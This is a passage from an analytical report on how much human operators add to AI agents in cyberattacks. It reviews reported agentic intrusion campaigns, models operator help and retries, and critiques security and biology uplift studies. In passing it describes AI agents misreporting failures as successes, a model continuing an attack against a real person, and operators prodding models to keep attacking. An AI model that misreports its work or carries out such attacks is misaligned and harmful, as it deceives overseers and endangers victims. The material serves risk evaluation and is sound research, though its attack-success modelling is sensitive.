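Clark and Walton could both be right. The agent needed no help with an error that caused an immediate failure, but a competent criminal would probably have noticed the missing key, which caused no failure during the run. Noticing it would not have changed the result if an evaluator had scored the attack on whether the agent encrypted the data, because the agent had already done that. It might have turned a failure into a success if the score had depended on whether the attacker could return the data for a ransom.

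Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* puts the two cases on one scale, with AI execution rising from 80–90% in November 2025 to 100% in July 2026. But the two figures measure different things. Anthropic estimated the AI's share of the effort in the GTG-1002 campaign, which had about 30 targets, while Sysdig judged whether a person had directed the steps of one attack. Cisco notes that the GTG-1002 operators stepped in at four to six decision points. Between those points, that campaign could also count as fully automated by Sysdig's measure.

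Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more cases, and The Tribune's *Anthropic tightens safeguards to prevent AI-powered phishing and data theft by hackers* covers one of them in some detail. The security company CrowdStrike reported four campaigns from May to August 2026, according to kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*. Symantec researchers captured the instructions of an agent built to work without approval, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*.

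| Case | What people supplied | What the agents did | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data theft from a software provider and about 200 of its customers | Very little of the work | Nearly all of the work, in about 34 hours | The Tribune |
| Attacks on at least 15 medical organisations in Argentina | A scenario written in advance, and a system of two agents | One agent chose the next step from the scenario and the other carried it out | kv.by |
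| Attacks on Indonesian government sites | More than 800 ready-made "skills", and occasional prompting by hand to keep the model trying | Most of the technical work, for an operator with limited training | kv.by |
| Data theft by a Russian-speaking group | A seven-stage workflow that started with one command | Chose the methods, with wide autonomy | kv.by |
| Agent captured by Symantec | A goal and about 74 tools | Designed for up to 100,000 actions without approval, though Symantec never let its tools run | Infosecurity Magazine |

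Some operators do almost nothing during a run and others prompt the agent repeatedly, but all of them prepared something beforehand. According to SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning*, Google warned in November 2026 about frameworks that need even less preparation, in which an attacker provides a target and an objective and a planning agent distributes the work.

These reports aren't a fair sample of attacks. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones and says they aren't typical misuse. An earlier Anthropic study covered only the 832 banned accounts that the company had enough detail to assess thoroughly, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*. Attacks in which people did most of the work may attract less attention, and undetected attacks can't be reported at all.

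They also bear more on uplift than on team gain. Anthropic tried to judge how much more harm attackers caused with AI than without it, in speed, scale and depth. It reported that individuals had run campaigns that would once have needed a team of specialists, according to The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks*. That is a difference between HA and H, and it doesn't show how much the operator added, because an agent that replaces a team of specialists might still depend heavily on its one remaining operator or not need one at all.

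### What operators supply

Every operator in these cases chose a goal. Evaluators also choose the goal in a solo test, but they give the agent a fixed target, while a criminal can look for an easy one. Picking a poorly protected company may raise a criminal's chance of success more than helping the agent attack a well-protected one. Neither the solo score nor the team score on a fixed set of tasks includes the effect of that choice.

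Operators also supply information or material that the agent wouldn't otherwise have, such as the 800 skills in Indonesia, the prepared scenario in Argentina and possibly the unexplained credentials in the Sysdig case. An evaluator could copy this preparation by giving a solo agent the same material at the start, but couldn't copy the help of an operator who supplies a file midway through the run because the agent has just discovered that it needs it.

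As far as Anthropic could see, the main thing the GTG-1002 operators did beyond giving approval was notice false results. Some of this takes little skill, because anyone can test a password by trying it. But recognising that an agent's "critical discovery" has been public for years takes knowledge of the field. Without it, an operator may believe the agent and base the rest of his plan on the mistake.

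Agents can also get stuck, and an operator can get them moving again. In the Indonesian case, a man with little technical ability did this just by urging the model to continue. Getting an agent to change course may be harder. Anthropic ran experiments with its model Mythos 5, which had mistaken real people for part of a simulation during a test. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the company found that after several steps the model took its own progress notes as confirmation that it was on the right path. When researchers added a warning to the notes before the model acted, the share of runs in which it went ahead fell from 83% to 13%. Once it had started, it stopped by itself in only 2% of runs, and explicit evidence of the mistake raised this to 5%.

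That experiment tested whether a model would stop doing harm, so its result may not carry over exactly to an agent stuck on a technical problem. It does suggest that the same correction helps much more early in a run than late. An operator could also restart the agent without the misleading notes.

Finally, an operator can do steps that the agent can't do at all. This is clearer in laboratory biology than in the recorded attacks, which provide little evidence of it because nearly everything took place on computers. After the GTG-1002 intrusions, Anthropic saw signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term work, but it couldn't see whether those teams did anything that Claude couldn't have done.

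### A chain of steps

A simple model can show how much it might be worth to notice and repair mistakes. Suppose an attack consists of n steps in a row, all of which have to succeed, and the agent gets each one right with probability p. Working alone, it completes the attack with probability p^n. Now add an operator who notices a failed step with probability d and, once he has noticed it, repairs it with probability r. A step can come out right because the agent succeeds, with probability p, or because the agent fails and the operator notices and repairs the failure, with probability (1 − p)dr. The team completes the whole attack with probability

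(p + (1 − p)dr)^n

"The Last Ones" has 32 steps (n = 32). If the agent completes each step with probability p = 0.95, it succeeds alone 0.95^32, or about 19%, of the time. An operator with dr = 0.5 turns half of the failed steps into successes, which raises the probability per step to 0.975 and the team's success rate to 44%. With dr = 0.8, the probability per step is 0.99 and the team succeeds about 72% of the time.

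The operator's effect depends only on the product of d, the share of failures they notice, and r, the share of those they can repair. An operator who notices every failure but can repair half of them has the same effect as one who notices half but can repair any of them. A novice who watches constantly and can only tell the agent to try again might therefore be as useful as an expert who checks in now and then.

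The value of the same help depends a lot on how good the agent is:

| Agent's success rate per step | Solo score | Team score, dr = 0.5 | Team score, dr = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.08% | 3% | 27% |
| 90% | 3% | 19% | 52% |
| 95% | 19% | 44% | 72% |
| 99% | 72% | 85% | 94% |

With dr = 0.5, the team gain is about 3 points for the weakest agent, 16 and 25 points for the next two, and 13 points for the strongest. A weak agent makes so many mistakes that repairing half of them still leaves too many, and a strong agent makes few mistakes to repair. A solo score would therefore mislead an evaluator most for agents in the middle of the range, if operators repair half of the failures. Neither d nor r has been measured in any recorded attack, so these figures only illustrate how the model behaves.

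The probability p should include the agent's own corrections, such as the login fix in the Sysdig case. Suppose an agent gets a step right at the first attempt 80% of the time and fixes three quarters of its failures. Then p is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.95, and the agent's chance of completing 32 steps rises from 0.08% to 19% with no human involved. The operator is left with the failures that the agent didn't notice or couldn't fix. These are likely to be harder, so d and r could fall as agents get better at correcting themselves.

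With p = 0.95, the agent fails 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 steps on average over a full run. An operator who knew where those failures were would need to step in only once or twice, but unless the agent reports its failures honestly, the operator has to watch all 32 steps to find them. With dr = 0.5, the operator repairs half of the failed steps but rescues only 31% of the runs that would otherwise have failed, because some of those runs contain more than one failure.

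The GTG-1002 operators reviewed the work at a few decision points instead of after every step. We can model this by treating each block of eight steps as one big step. The agent gets a whole block right with probability 0.95^8, or about 66%. If an operator who reviews each block repairs half of the bad ones, the team completes all four blocks 48% of the time. This is slightly better than the 44% with a check on every step, because one repair in this model fixes every mistake in a block. In practice, a mistake that is several steps old is harder to find and undo. If the operator repairs only 30% of the bad blocks, the team succeeds 34% of the time, still well above the agent's 19% alone. Four reviews lasting minutes could therefore raise the success rate considerably, even though they would be a very small share of the work.

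### Help compared with retries

An attacker can also rerun the agent instead of helping it. If one solo attempt succeeds 19% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.19)^10, or about 88%. That is higher than the success rate of a single run with either of the operators above. Three solo attempts (48%) succeed more often than one run with dr = 0.5, and six match one run with dr = 0.8, at about 72.5%.

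Retries don't help when the agent always fails one of the steps. Suppose it succeeds 95% of the time at each of 31 steps and never succeeds at the remaining one. Its solo score is zero, but with an operator who has dr = 0.5 at every step, the team succeeds 0.975^31 × 0.5, or about 23%, of the time.

He could do better by concentrating on the impossible step. If he always does that step himself and leaves the rest to the agent, a single run succeeds 0.95^31, or about 20%, of the time. That is slightly worse than the 23%, but he steps in only once per run, so he has time for more runs. Ten of them give a 90% chance of at least one success. The person gets the agent past the step it always fails and retries make up for its occasional mistakes, so together they can achieve far more than either does alone.

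Two agents with the same low solo score can gain very different amounts from an operator. On a 32-step task, an agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time and one that succeeds 95% of the time on 31 steps but always fails the other would probably both score zero in ten runs. An operator who did one step himself would hardly change the first agent's result, but by doing the step the second always fails, he could raise its chance of at least one success in ten runs from zero to 90%. Evaluators could tell the two agents apart by recording where each run ended, since the second would never get past that step.

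The value of a retry also depends on the attacker's aim. A criminal who will take money from any victim can have the agent attack 30 companies. With a 19% chance of success at each, he would expect about six successes, and if the attempts were independent he would almost certainly get at least one. A spy who needs documents from one ministry can't spread his attempts across targets, and if the agent always fails at one step in that ministry's network, the spy needs help to get past it.

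### When the assumptions fail

The comparison above assumes that errors are independent, that retries carry no penalty and that no defender reacts. It also assumes that the operator never spoils a step that the agent got right.

Ten attempts by the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, because each one has the same gaps in its knowledge. If they were independent, an agent with an average solo score of 19% would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 88% of the time. Suppose instead that the agent succeeds 39% of the time on half of the targets and never on the other half, which keeps the average at about 19%. Ten attempts at a randomly chosen target then succeed at least once about 50% of the time. If the agent always succeeds on 19% of targets and never on the rest, the chance stays at 19% after any number of attempts.

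Errors within a run can also be related, which can reduce the value of an operator. Suppose that in half of all runs the agent understands the system and gets every step right, and in the other half it succeeds at 90% of steps. The average is still 95% per step, but the solo score is now 52%, and an operator with dr = 0.5 raises it to 60%. The team gain is 8 points, compared with 25 when the same number of errors fell at random, because the errors are concentrated in runs that usually fail even with the operator's help.

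The operator's chance of noticing an error may also depend on the type of error. Suppose he repairs 90% of the failures he notices. If he notices 90% of the failures that the agent reports and 20% of those it presents as successes, and each kind makes up half of the total, then d averages 0.55 and dr is about 0.5. If the agent reported all of its failures, dr would rise to 0.81 and the team score would rise from 44% to 74%, with no change in the agent's skill or its solo score of 19%.

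A solo run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85, so an attacker who reran the agent until it succeeded, with a 19% success rate, would spend about $440 on computing per success. An operator with dr = 0.5 reduces the runs needed per success from about 5.2 to 2.2, which saves money if his time costs less than about $110 per run. If he has to watch for 15 hours, the break-even rate is about $7 an hour, and retrying is cheaper for most people. If he spends half an hour on reviews, the rate is about $220 an hour, and helping is probably cheaper.

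Some attackers don't pay for computing. Symantec's researchers noted that the operators of the agent they captured used other people's models without permission, leaving those people to pay, Infosecurity Magazine reported. These operators can retry for free, though retrying takes time and they risk losing access each time.

Somebody also has to find out which attempts succeeded. A real attacker has no scoring program, so he has to rely on the agent's report or check for himself. If an agent claims success in half of its failed runs, ten attempts produce about two real successes and four false ones, and the operator has to check six claims to find the two. False findings like those in the GTG-1002 campaign therefore make retries more work too, which is a reason to expect people to stay involved even when an attacker relies on making many attempts.

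In most tests a failed attempt leaves the target unchanged, but a real defender may notice the attempt and close the route. If each failure has a 50% chance of ending the campaign this way, the chance of success over ten solo attempts falls from 88% to 32%. One run with an operator who has dr = 0.5 then becomes the better choice, with a 44% chance of success, and ten runs with that operator give 62%. A careful operator therefore adds more when a failure can end the campaign. The AI company can also react. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 because the group kept its attack going, and it banned the accounts as it identified them, so each extra attempt also raises the risk of losing access to the agent.

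An operator who slows the attack down gives defenders more time to stop it, which can make him less valuable. Suppose the agent would finish in 15 hours by itself but takes 40 when it has to wait for the operator to wake up and review its work. If the defenders have a 1% chance per hour of discovering and stopping the attack, the agent alone succeeds about 17% of the time and the team with dr = 0.5 about 30%. At 5% per hour, the agent alone succeeds 9% of the time and the team 6%. Their chances of success are equal at about 3.3% per hour.

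## Security experiments with people, agents and teams

Security contests and trials come closer than the recorded attacks to showing what an operator adds, because researchers can set the same tasks for people and agents. Several groups have published such comparisons since late 2025. Each lacks at least one of H, A and HA, and some changed the model, the tools and the human's role at once.

### Students with an assistant

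*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour capture-the-flag competition on a university campus. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and got CTFriend, a chat assistant that gave them access to three Claude models. CTFriend had some tools of its own, but the students ran the commands it suggested and submitted the flags themselves. The organisers wrote 17 new challenges for the event, so the solutions were unlikely to be in any model's training data. Nine easy challenges were worth 300 points each, six medium ones 500 and two hard ones 1,000, for a total of 7,700.

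Tang and colleagues analysed 2,299 chat messages and found that the students' most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this", although most had expected before the competition to solve problems with the AI step by step. When the assistant proposed a command, the students usually ran it and pasted back the output, with a median gap of 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions. The author of the challenges read a sample of the logs and thought that these students were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer, without judging the steps themselves.

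Students who had solved more security problems with AI before succeeded in 62% of the tasks they gave the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little or no such experience. Some of the weakest teams repeatedly gave the assistant the same challenge in the same conversation, and succeeded only 13% of the time. The experienced students may also have been better at security, so their prompting may not explain the whole difference. But in some cases in the logs, a person's knowledge clearly helped. On a hard challenge involving the firmware of an unknown device, one team supplied pointed questions and observations and solved the whole first part, which was further than any of the agents got alone.

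Tang and colleagues tested those agents on the same 17 challenges. They combined four scaffolds with three Claude models and gave each of the 12 set-ups up to three attempts per challenge, with a larger budget each time. The best set-up, a security company's proprietary agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges for about $95. Its 4,900 points would have put it second among the human teams, which solved about 25% of the challenges on average, or just over four each.

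That looks like a strongly negative team gain, since people with the same models solved far fewer challenges than the best agent alone. But the agent also had better tools. It could install software, run commands and react to the results immediately, while a student had to carry commands and output back and forth. Even among agents, the scaffold made a large difference. Sonnet 4.5 solved 3 challenges in the weakest scaffold and 12 in the strongest. The agents also had an advantage in elicitation. Tang and colleagues wrote six versions of the prompt for Claude Code, which scored 4,600 points with Sonnet 4.5, and reported only the best result. A student competing live couldn't make several attempts and count only the best one.

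The study has no measurement of H because the organisers didn't set up a group that worked without AI. The human teams' solve rates also include the 54 competitors outside the study, who may have used other AI tools or none, so these rates mix H and HA.

Tang and colleagues conclude that people and agents have complementary strengths. The results when people stepped in to help the best agent support this better than the paper's main example, reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form). The paper reports that human teams did 10.47 percentage points better at reverse engineering, but that figure is the sum of the gaps on three challenges. The average gap is about 3.5 points, and the agents' average includes weak set-ups that solved almost nothing. The best agent solved two of the three challenges, a better record than the average human team's.

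### Helping the best agent with its failures

The proprietary agent can also run in a mode that Tang and colleagues call "pair hacking", in which a person watches the agent work and can give it a hint, install a tool or do a step on its behalf. Tang and colleagues asked the agent's developers to use this mode on the five challenges it had failed. The developers solved two more, worth 800 points, which brought the total to 5,700 and would have won the competition.

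This is the only direct measurement of team gain in these studies. The solo score was 12 of 17 (71%) and the team score was 14 of 17 (82%), a team gain of about 12 points and a rescue rate of two in five. The developers revisited only the failures, so the gain could not have been negative. An operator present from the start might also have spoiled some of the 12 successes, for example by stopping a slow approach that would have worked.

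The operators had built the agent themselves, so they knew its behavior and weaknesses better than most attackers would, and they had an interest in a good result. They also knew from the solo runs which challenges the agent had failed. A novice would probably have helped it solve fewer of them, though nobody tested this.

No one gave the agent more unaided attempts at the five challenges either. If it had a 20% chance of solving each one per attempt, it would have had about a 26% chance of solving at least two with one more such attempt at each.

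More attempts alone would probably not have been enough in the one case that Tang and colleagues describe in detail. The challenge was a program with a graphical window, which wouldn't start because the agent's sandbox had no display. The agent spent its entire budget trying to start it. A person with reverse-engineering experience then stepped in three times. They had the agent study the code instead of running it, gave it a word list that a firewall had stopped it from downloading, and prompted it to look at more of the code after it had checked one part.

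The missing display and the blocked download were faults in the test environment. If an evaluator had fixed them beforehand, the solo score might have risen instead, and the same improvement would have counted as elicitation. The other two interventions are better evidence of what an operator adds, because someone had to see that the agent was stuck on the wrong problem and know what a reverse engineer would do next. In the previous section's chain model, that person supplied both d and r.

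### RAND's randomised trial

A randomised trial assigns people to conditions at random, which avoids the problem of students in a competition choosing their own teams and tools. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at the research organisation RAND and commissioned by AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked steps that made up a complete operation. About half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others worked without AI.

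The trial measured people working without AI (H) and with it (HA), and most differences between the two were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for participants with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

A trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. Suppose half the participants were novices, with 39 in each group, and that 20% of the novices without AI completed the chain, compared with 38% of those with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +38 points. If the true effect were 18 points, a trial like this would find a statistically significant result less than half the time. The RAND results therefore don't rule out that the models helped novices, but they don't establish that the help was worth 18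 points.

Novices gained the most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skill, or the motivation to carry on, rather than making them better at every step. Such help adds little to the chance of finishing a whole chain. In a hypothetical five-step chain, a novice has a 40% chance of completing the first step and a 50% chance at each of the others. If AI doubles the chance at the first step to 80% and changes nothing else, the chance of finishing the chain rises from 2.5% to 5%.

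Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither speedup was statistically significant. Because the comparison excludes people who didn't finish, it would understate the speedup for novices if AI helped some slower ones finish who would otherwise have given up.

Refusals hindered some participants. Half of those with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. Solo tests usually run without such safeguards, so subtracting a solo score from RAND's HA would mix the effect of the people with the effect of the safeguards.

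The trial had no group of agents working alone, but a few months later some of the same researchers filled part of that gap.

### The same challenges with an agent

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and the computing for all of them cost less than $20 in total. The people in the trial had eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only to work around hung processes.

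RAND's retest changed three things at once. It used newer models, an agent that runs commands itself instead of a chatbot, and a researcher who barely intervened instead of a participant who did much of the work. Three factors with two options each make eight combinations, and RAND tested only two.

The newer models probably account for a good part of the improvement. In the student competition, no scaffold did well with Claude Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model. The best scaffold scored 1,100 points with Haiku and 4,900 with Sonnet 4.5.

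Switching from a chatbot to an agent may have mattered as much. Opus 4.1, one of the models RAND's participants used, solved 10 of the 17 student competition challenges on its own when it ran in the best scaffold. The tasks were different, so this doesn't show that Opus 4.1 could have completed RAND's harder chains by itself, but it might have completed some. Claude Code was already available, since the GTG-1002 operators were using it in the month the trial began. If the 2025 models could have solved the harder chains inside an agent, the trial understated what a novice could have done at the time, because its participants used chatbots.

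Running the 2025 models in Claude Code on the same challenges would show how much came from the newer models. Giving a new group of novices the 4.6 models as chatbots would show how much depended on the agent. Both experiments would be cheaper than the original trial, especially the first, which needs no participants.

The last factor is oversight. Dealing with a hung process is an intervention, so RAND's result isn't strictly a solo score. If one run in three had hung permanently without intervention, the solo score would have been 67% rather than 100%. But restarting a hung process takes hardly any security skill, and a timer that stops any command after a fixed period could probably handle it instead, so the result is much closer to A than to HA.

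Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what these challenges require. No novices took part in the retest, but the inference is reasonable because the researchers contributed so little. It also reverses the trial's finding. If people without AI almost never finish the harder chains and an agent finishes them by itself, uplift on those chains is close to 100 percentage points for anyone who lets the agent work alone, and the team gain can't be above zero.

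In one run, a model found a target that a different model had already partly exploited. It used that progress, so the run's time and cost understate what a fresh attempt would have taken. An operator with no technical skill could help in a similar way by passing one agent's results to another.

### RAND's recommendations

After the trial, Aguirre and colleagues recommended that evaluators routinely study people working with AI when assessing cyber capabilities. They wanted researchers to agree on common benchmarks for uplift and to focus on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. They also called on regulators to require developers to report how much uplift their models might provide.

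The retest complicates this advice. A developer that followed it in late 2025, testing with chatbots for several months, could have reported little uplift just before agents made the result obsolete. Rerunning the challenges with agents cost under $20, so a developer could do this for every new model and keep the trials with people for tasks that the agents still fail.

Sperisen and colleagues recommended harder tests with active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks, because agents now solve static challenges too easily for the scores to be informative. They acknowledge that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. AISI's Zero Energy range had no human defenders, but it came closer to such a test because its machines ran automated protection software, according to Help Net Security. Peter Haigh of the UK's National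 Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security operations team. An operator who knows how such teams work might be most useful in evading them, though no published test has tried this.

### NeuroGrid

The comparison with the most participants comes from Hack The Box, a company that sells security training. Its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports on NeuroGrid, a 72-hour online contest in November 2025 with 36 challenges. Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, the 120 that used AI agents under human oversight solved 27% of the challenges on average, and the 958 human-only teams solved 16%.

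The headline figure, however, is that AI-assisted teams had a solve rate 3.2 times as high. Hack The Box got this by computing a ratio for every challenge and averaging the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved. Three invented challenges are enough to produce the same discrepancy:

| Invented challenge | Human-only teams | AI-assisted teams | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
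| Easy | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Medium | 10% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Hard | 1% | 6% | 6.0 |
| Average | 17% | 28.7% | 3.2 |

The ratio between the two average solve rates is only 1.7, the same as the ratio between Hack The Box's own averages of 27% and 16%. Both calculations are legitimate, but the difference in percentage points is more useful for estimating how many more attacks might succeed. AI-assisted teams led by 23.5 points on the "very easy" challenges (42.6% against 19.1%) and by 14.2 points on the "easy" ones (20.1% against 5.9%), even though the ratio was higher on the easy ones.

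The 11-point difference between the two groups' averages is a weaker estimate of uplift than RAND's because teams chose which side to enter. People who had an AI agent ready for a contest in late 2025 may have been more skilled or more committed than the average entrant, which would explain some of the difference. It's also hard to rule out chatbot use by human-only teams in an online contest, and that would make the estimate too low.

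The AI-assisted teams' advantage shrank among better teams, from 3.2 times overall to 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. In *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, Pogorelec (2026) reported in August that AI-assisted teams were faster in Hack The Box's benchmarks, but the best human team still solved more challenges.

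The two best teams aren't an even match, because the human-only team was the best of 958 and the AI-assisted team was the best of 120. Human-only teams solved three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved. Working with AI might have been a handicap on those challenges, but the difference in the number of teams could be enough to explain the result. If one team in 300 could solve a challenge, 120 equally able teams would all fail about two thirds of the time.

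The evidence conflicts on whether AI-assisted teams were faster overall. Hack The Box reports that they were 1.4 times as fast across all teams and about four times as fast among the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* agrees about the top teams but reports that AI-assisted teams were marginally slower on average across all teams that solved challenges. This could happen if one source used a median and the other a mean, and a few AI-assisted teams took very long, but that is only a guess. Either way, the comparison excludes teams that failed.

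Hack The Box's conclusion that "Human-AI hybrid models win and the data supports it at every tier" is broader than its data support. The best human-only team beat the best hybrid team. No agents competed without people, so the contest doesn't show that a hybrid team does better than its agent would alone.

### Professionals and agents on a live network

NeuroGrid had no agents working alone, while *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested people alone and agents alone but no teams combining the two. A penetration test is an authorised search for security flaws in a real system. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to test a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines, and gave several agents the same job. One was ARTEMIS, the researchers' own scaffold, in which a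 supervising model directs a changing group of sub-agents.

They scored each valid finding for its technical complexity and severity. The results below cover only the first 10 hours of work, to match the time the professionals had.

| Participant | Valid findings / submitted | Score | Rank of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best professional | 13 / 13 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 9 / 11 | 95.2 | 2 |
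| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 / 11 | 53.2 | 7 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 4 / 7 | 38.6 | 11 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 / 3 | 25.4 | 13 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 / 5 | 19.4 | 15 |

Three other agents found nothing. Two refused the task and one stalled early, so only the stalled agent's result is evidence about ability.

The ranking depends partly on a scoring formula that the researchers devised. But the better version of ARTEMIS comes second on severity alone and third on complexity alone, so its high place doesn't depend much on how they combined the two. That version cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 for a professional. The $18 an hour that Lin and colleagues emphasise was the cost of the version in seventh place.

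GPT-5 came seventh, eleventh and last in three different scaffolds. On the capture-the-flag benchmark Cybench, ARTEMIS scored 48.6% and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference that chance could explain. A scaffold that makes little difference on short challenges can therefore make a large one on a long, open-ended job, where the agent has to keep track of many possible targets. An operator might also help more on long jobs, although the scaffold may already do some of the same work.

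People and agents made different mistakes. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a machine that they could reach through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS missed it because it couldn't use graphical interfaces. It searched the web for known problems instead, and submitted some less serious ones. But both versions of ARTEMIS found a flaw in an older server that all the professionals had given up on when its page would not load in their browsers. ARTEMIS also submitted more false findings. It once took a response from a login page as proof that it had logged in, a mistake that a person looking at the screen would be unlikely to make.

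These differences suggest that a professional working with ARTEMIS could find more than either would alone. Lin and colleagues didn't test that, but they did try something close to an operator's help. They took four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS with GPT-5 had missed, and had the agent look for each one again with different amounts of information. It found three with the most detailed hints, two with either medium or light hints, one when it knew only which machine to examine, and none when it had only general information about the flaw. The researchers conclude that the agent could exploit flaws but often failed to recognise them.

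The hints came before each run, so they aren't interventions. There was also only one run for each combination of flaw and hint, and the agent found one flaw with the least information but missed it with the most, which suggests that chance played a large part. More importantly, the researchers wrote the hints knowing where the flaws were. An operator without that knowledge can't give a detailed hint, although an expert could sometimes guess well enough to give a useful one. Vague hints barely helped. For a novice, the results with the two least informative kinds of hint, one success in eight runs, are probably more realistic.

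A researcher watched every agent and could stop it, and the university's IT staff, who knew about the test, approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. These arrangements protected the network and made the job easier for both agents and professionals, so they affect how well the scores would carry over to a defended network more than they affect the ranking.

### What "human in the loop" can mean

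Tang and colleagues call NeuroGrid an "AI-only" contest, while Hack The Box says that its AI teams had a human in the loop. The label makes a large difference, because the teams' scores would be A under the first description and HA under the second. Deciding between them requires knowing what the people did during the contest, which probably varied from team to team.

*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026), a University of Virginia study, compared two versions of PentestGPT, a penetration-testing scaffold. In the older version, the human had almost no influence. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 chose every action, and a person ran the commands and returned the output but couldn't correct the model or change its plan. The newer version used Claude Opus 4.8 and ran without a human. It solved all three practice machines, while the older version solved only one and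 completed about half of the steps on the other two.

The model, the scaffold and the memory system changed as well, so this result doesn't show that removing the human helps. Lovelace and colleagues say that they can't explain the difference. The person in the older version also did nothing that software couldn't do, apart from describing the screen when a step needed a graphical interface. The students who pasted commands back and forth within seconds had nearly the same role, except that they could have intervened and mostly didn't.

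The failures are more informative about what a real operator could add. Neither system did better when Lovelace and colleagues gave it a record of what it had already explored, although losing track of earlier findings is the usual suspected cause of stalling. In the stalled runs of the older system that they could review, the agent already had the evidence for a way forward but never made a concrete plan from it. Reminding it of earlier findings would probably not have helped much, but an operator who could see what the findings meant might have. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and the newer system didn't fail on the three machines, so the problem may be less common in current agents.

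Across these studies, the gain from adding a human to the agent (HA − A) can be calculated only for the five challenges that one agent's developers revisited. No study tested people alone, the agent alone and the team on the same tasks, so none can show whether a team beats both the people and the agent working separately.

| Study | People alone (H) | Agent alone (A) | People with AI (HA) | Main difficulty in comparing them |
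| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student competition, Tang and colleagues | No | 12 of 17 challenges for the best agent | Students with a chat assistant, and developers who raised the best agent to 14 of 17 | The developers revisited only failures, with no extra unaided attempts |
| RAND trial, Aguirre and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, 18 points above H for novices on the easiest chain | Small groups, and chatbots instead of agents |
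| RAND retest, Sperisen and colleagues | From the earlier trial | All challenges, with help for hung processes | No | Newer models and an agent at the same time |
| NeuroGrid, Hack The Box | 16% of challenges | No | 27% of challenges | Teams chose their own side |
| University network, Lin and colleagues | Ten professionals | Second and seventh of 15 for ARTEMIS | No, only hints before some runs | Ten people, with one run for each version of ARTEMIS |
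| PentestGPT, Lovelace and colleagues | No | 3 of 3 machines | 1 of 3 machines, with a person who only ran commands | Model, scaffold and memory all changed |

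## Biology experiments with people, models and teams

Unlike the security researchers, biology researchers have tested people, models and teams on the same tasks, but only on paper or on a computer. Biology also involves physical work, such as handling tiny volumes of liquid or noticing that a dish of cells looks unhealthy, which a language model can't do without a person or a robot. A model's solo score in biology therefore usually covers only answering questions, planning and analysing data, although OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns a novice who would also have to do the laboratory work.

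### Written and computer tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices tasks from eight benchmarks relevant to biosecurity. Most of the researchers worked at the AI data company Scale AI or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did the long coding tasks, usually one each, with or without models.

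Participants could consult several of the available models, which included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. They had 90 minutes for each multiple-choice question, four to six hours for short-answer questions and coding tasks, and up to 13 hours for a long virology design exercise.

Overall, the models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of 12 percentage points, or about 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

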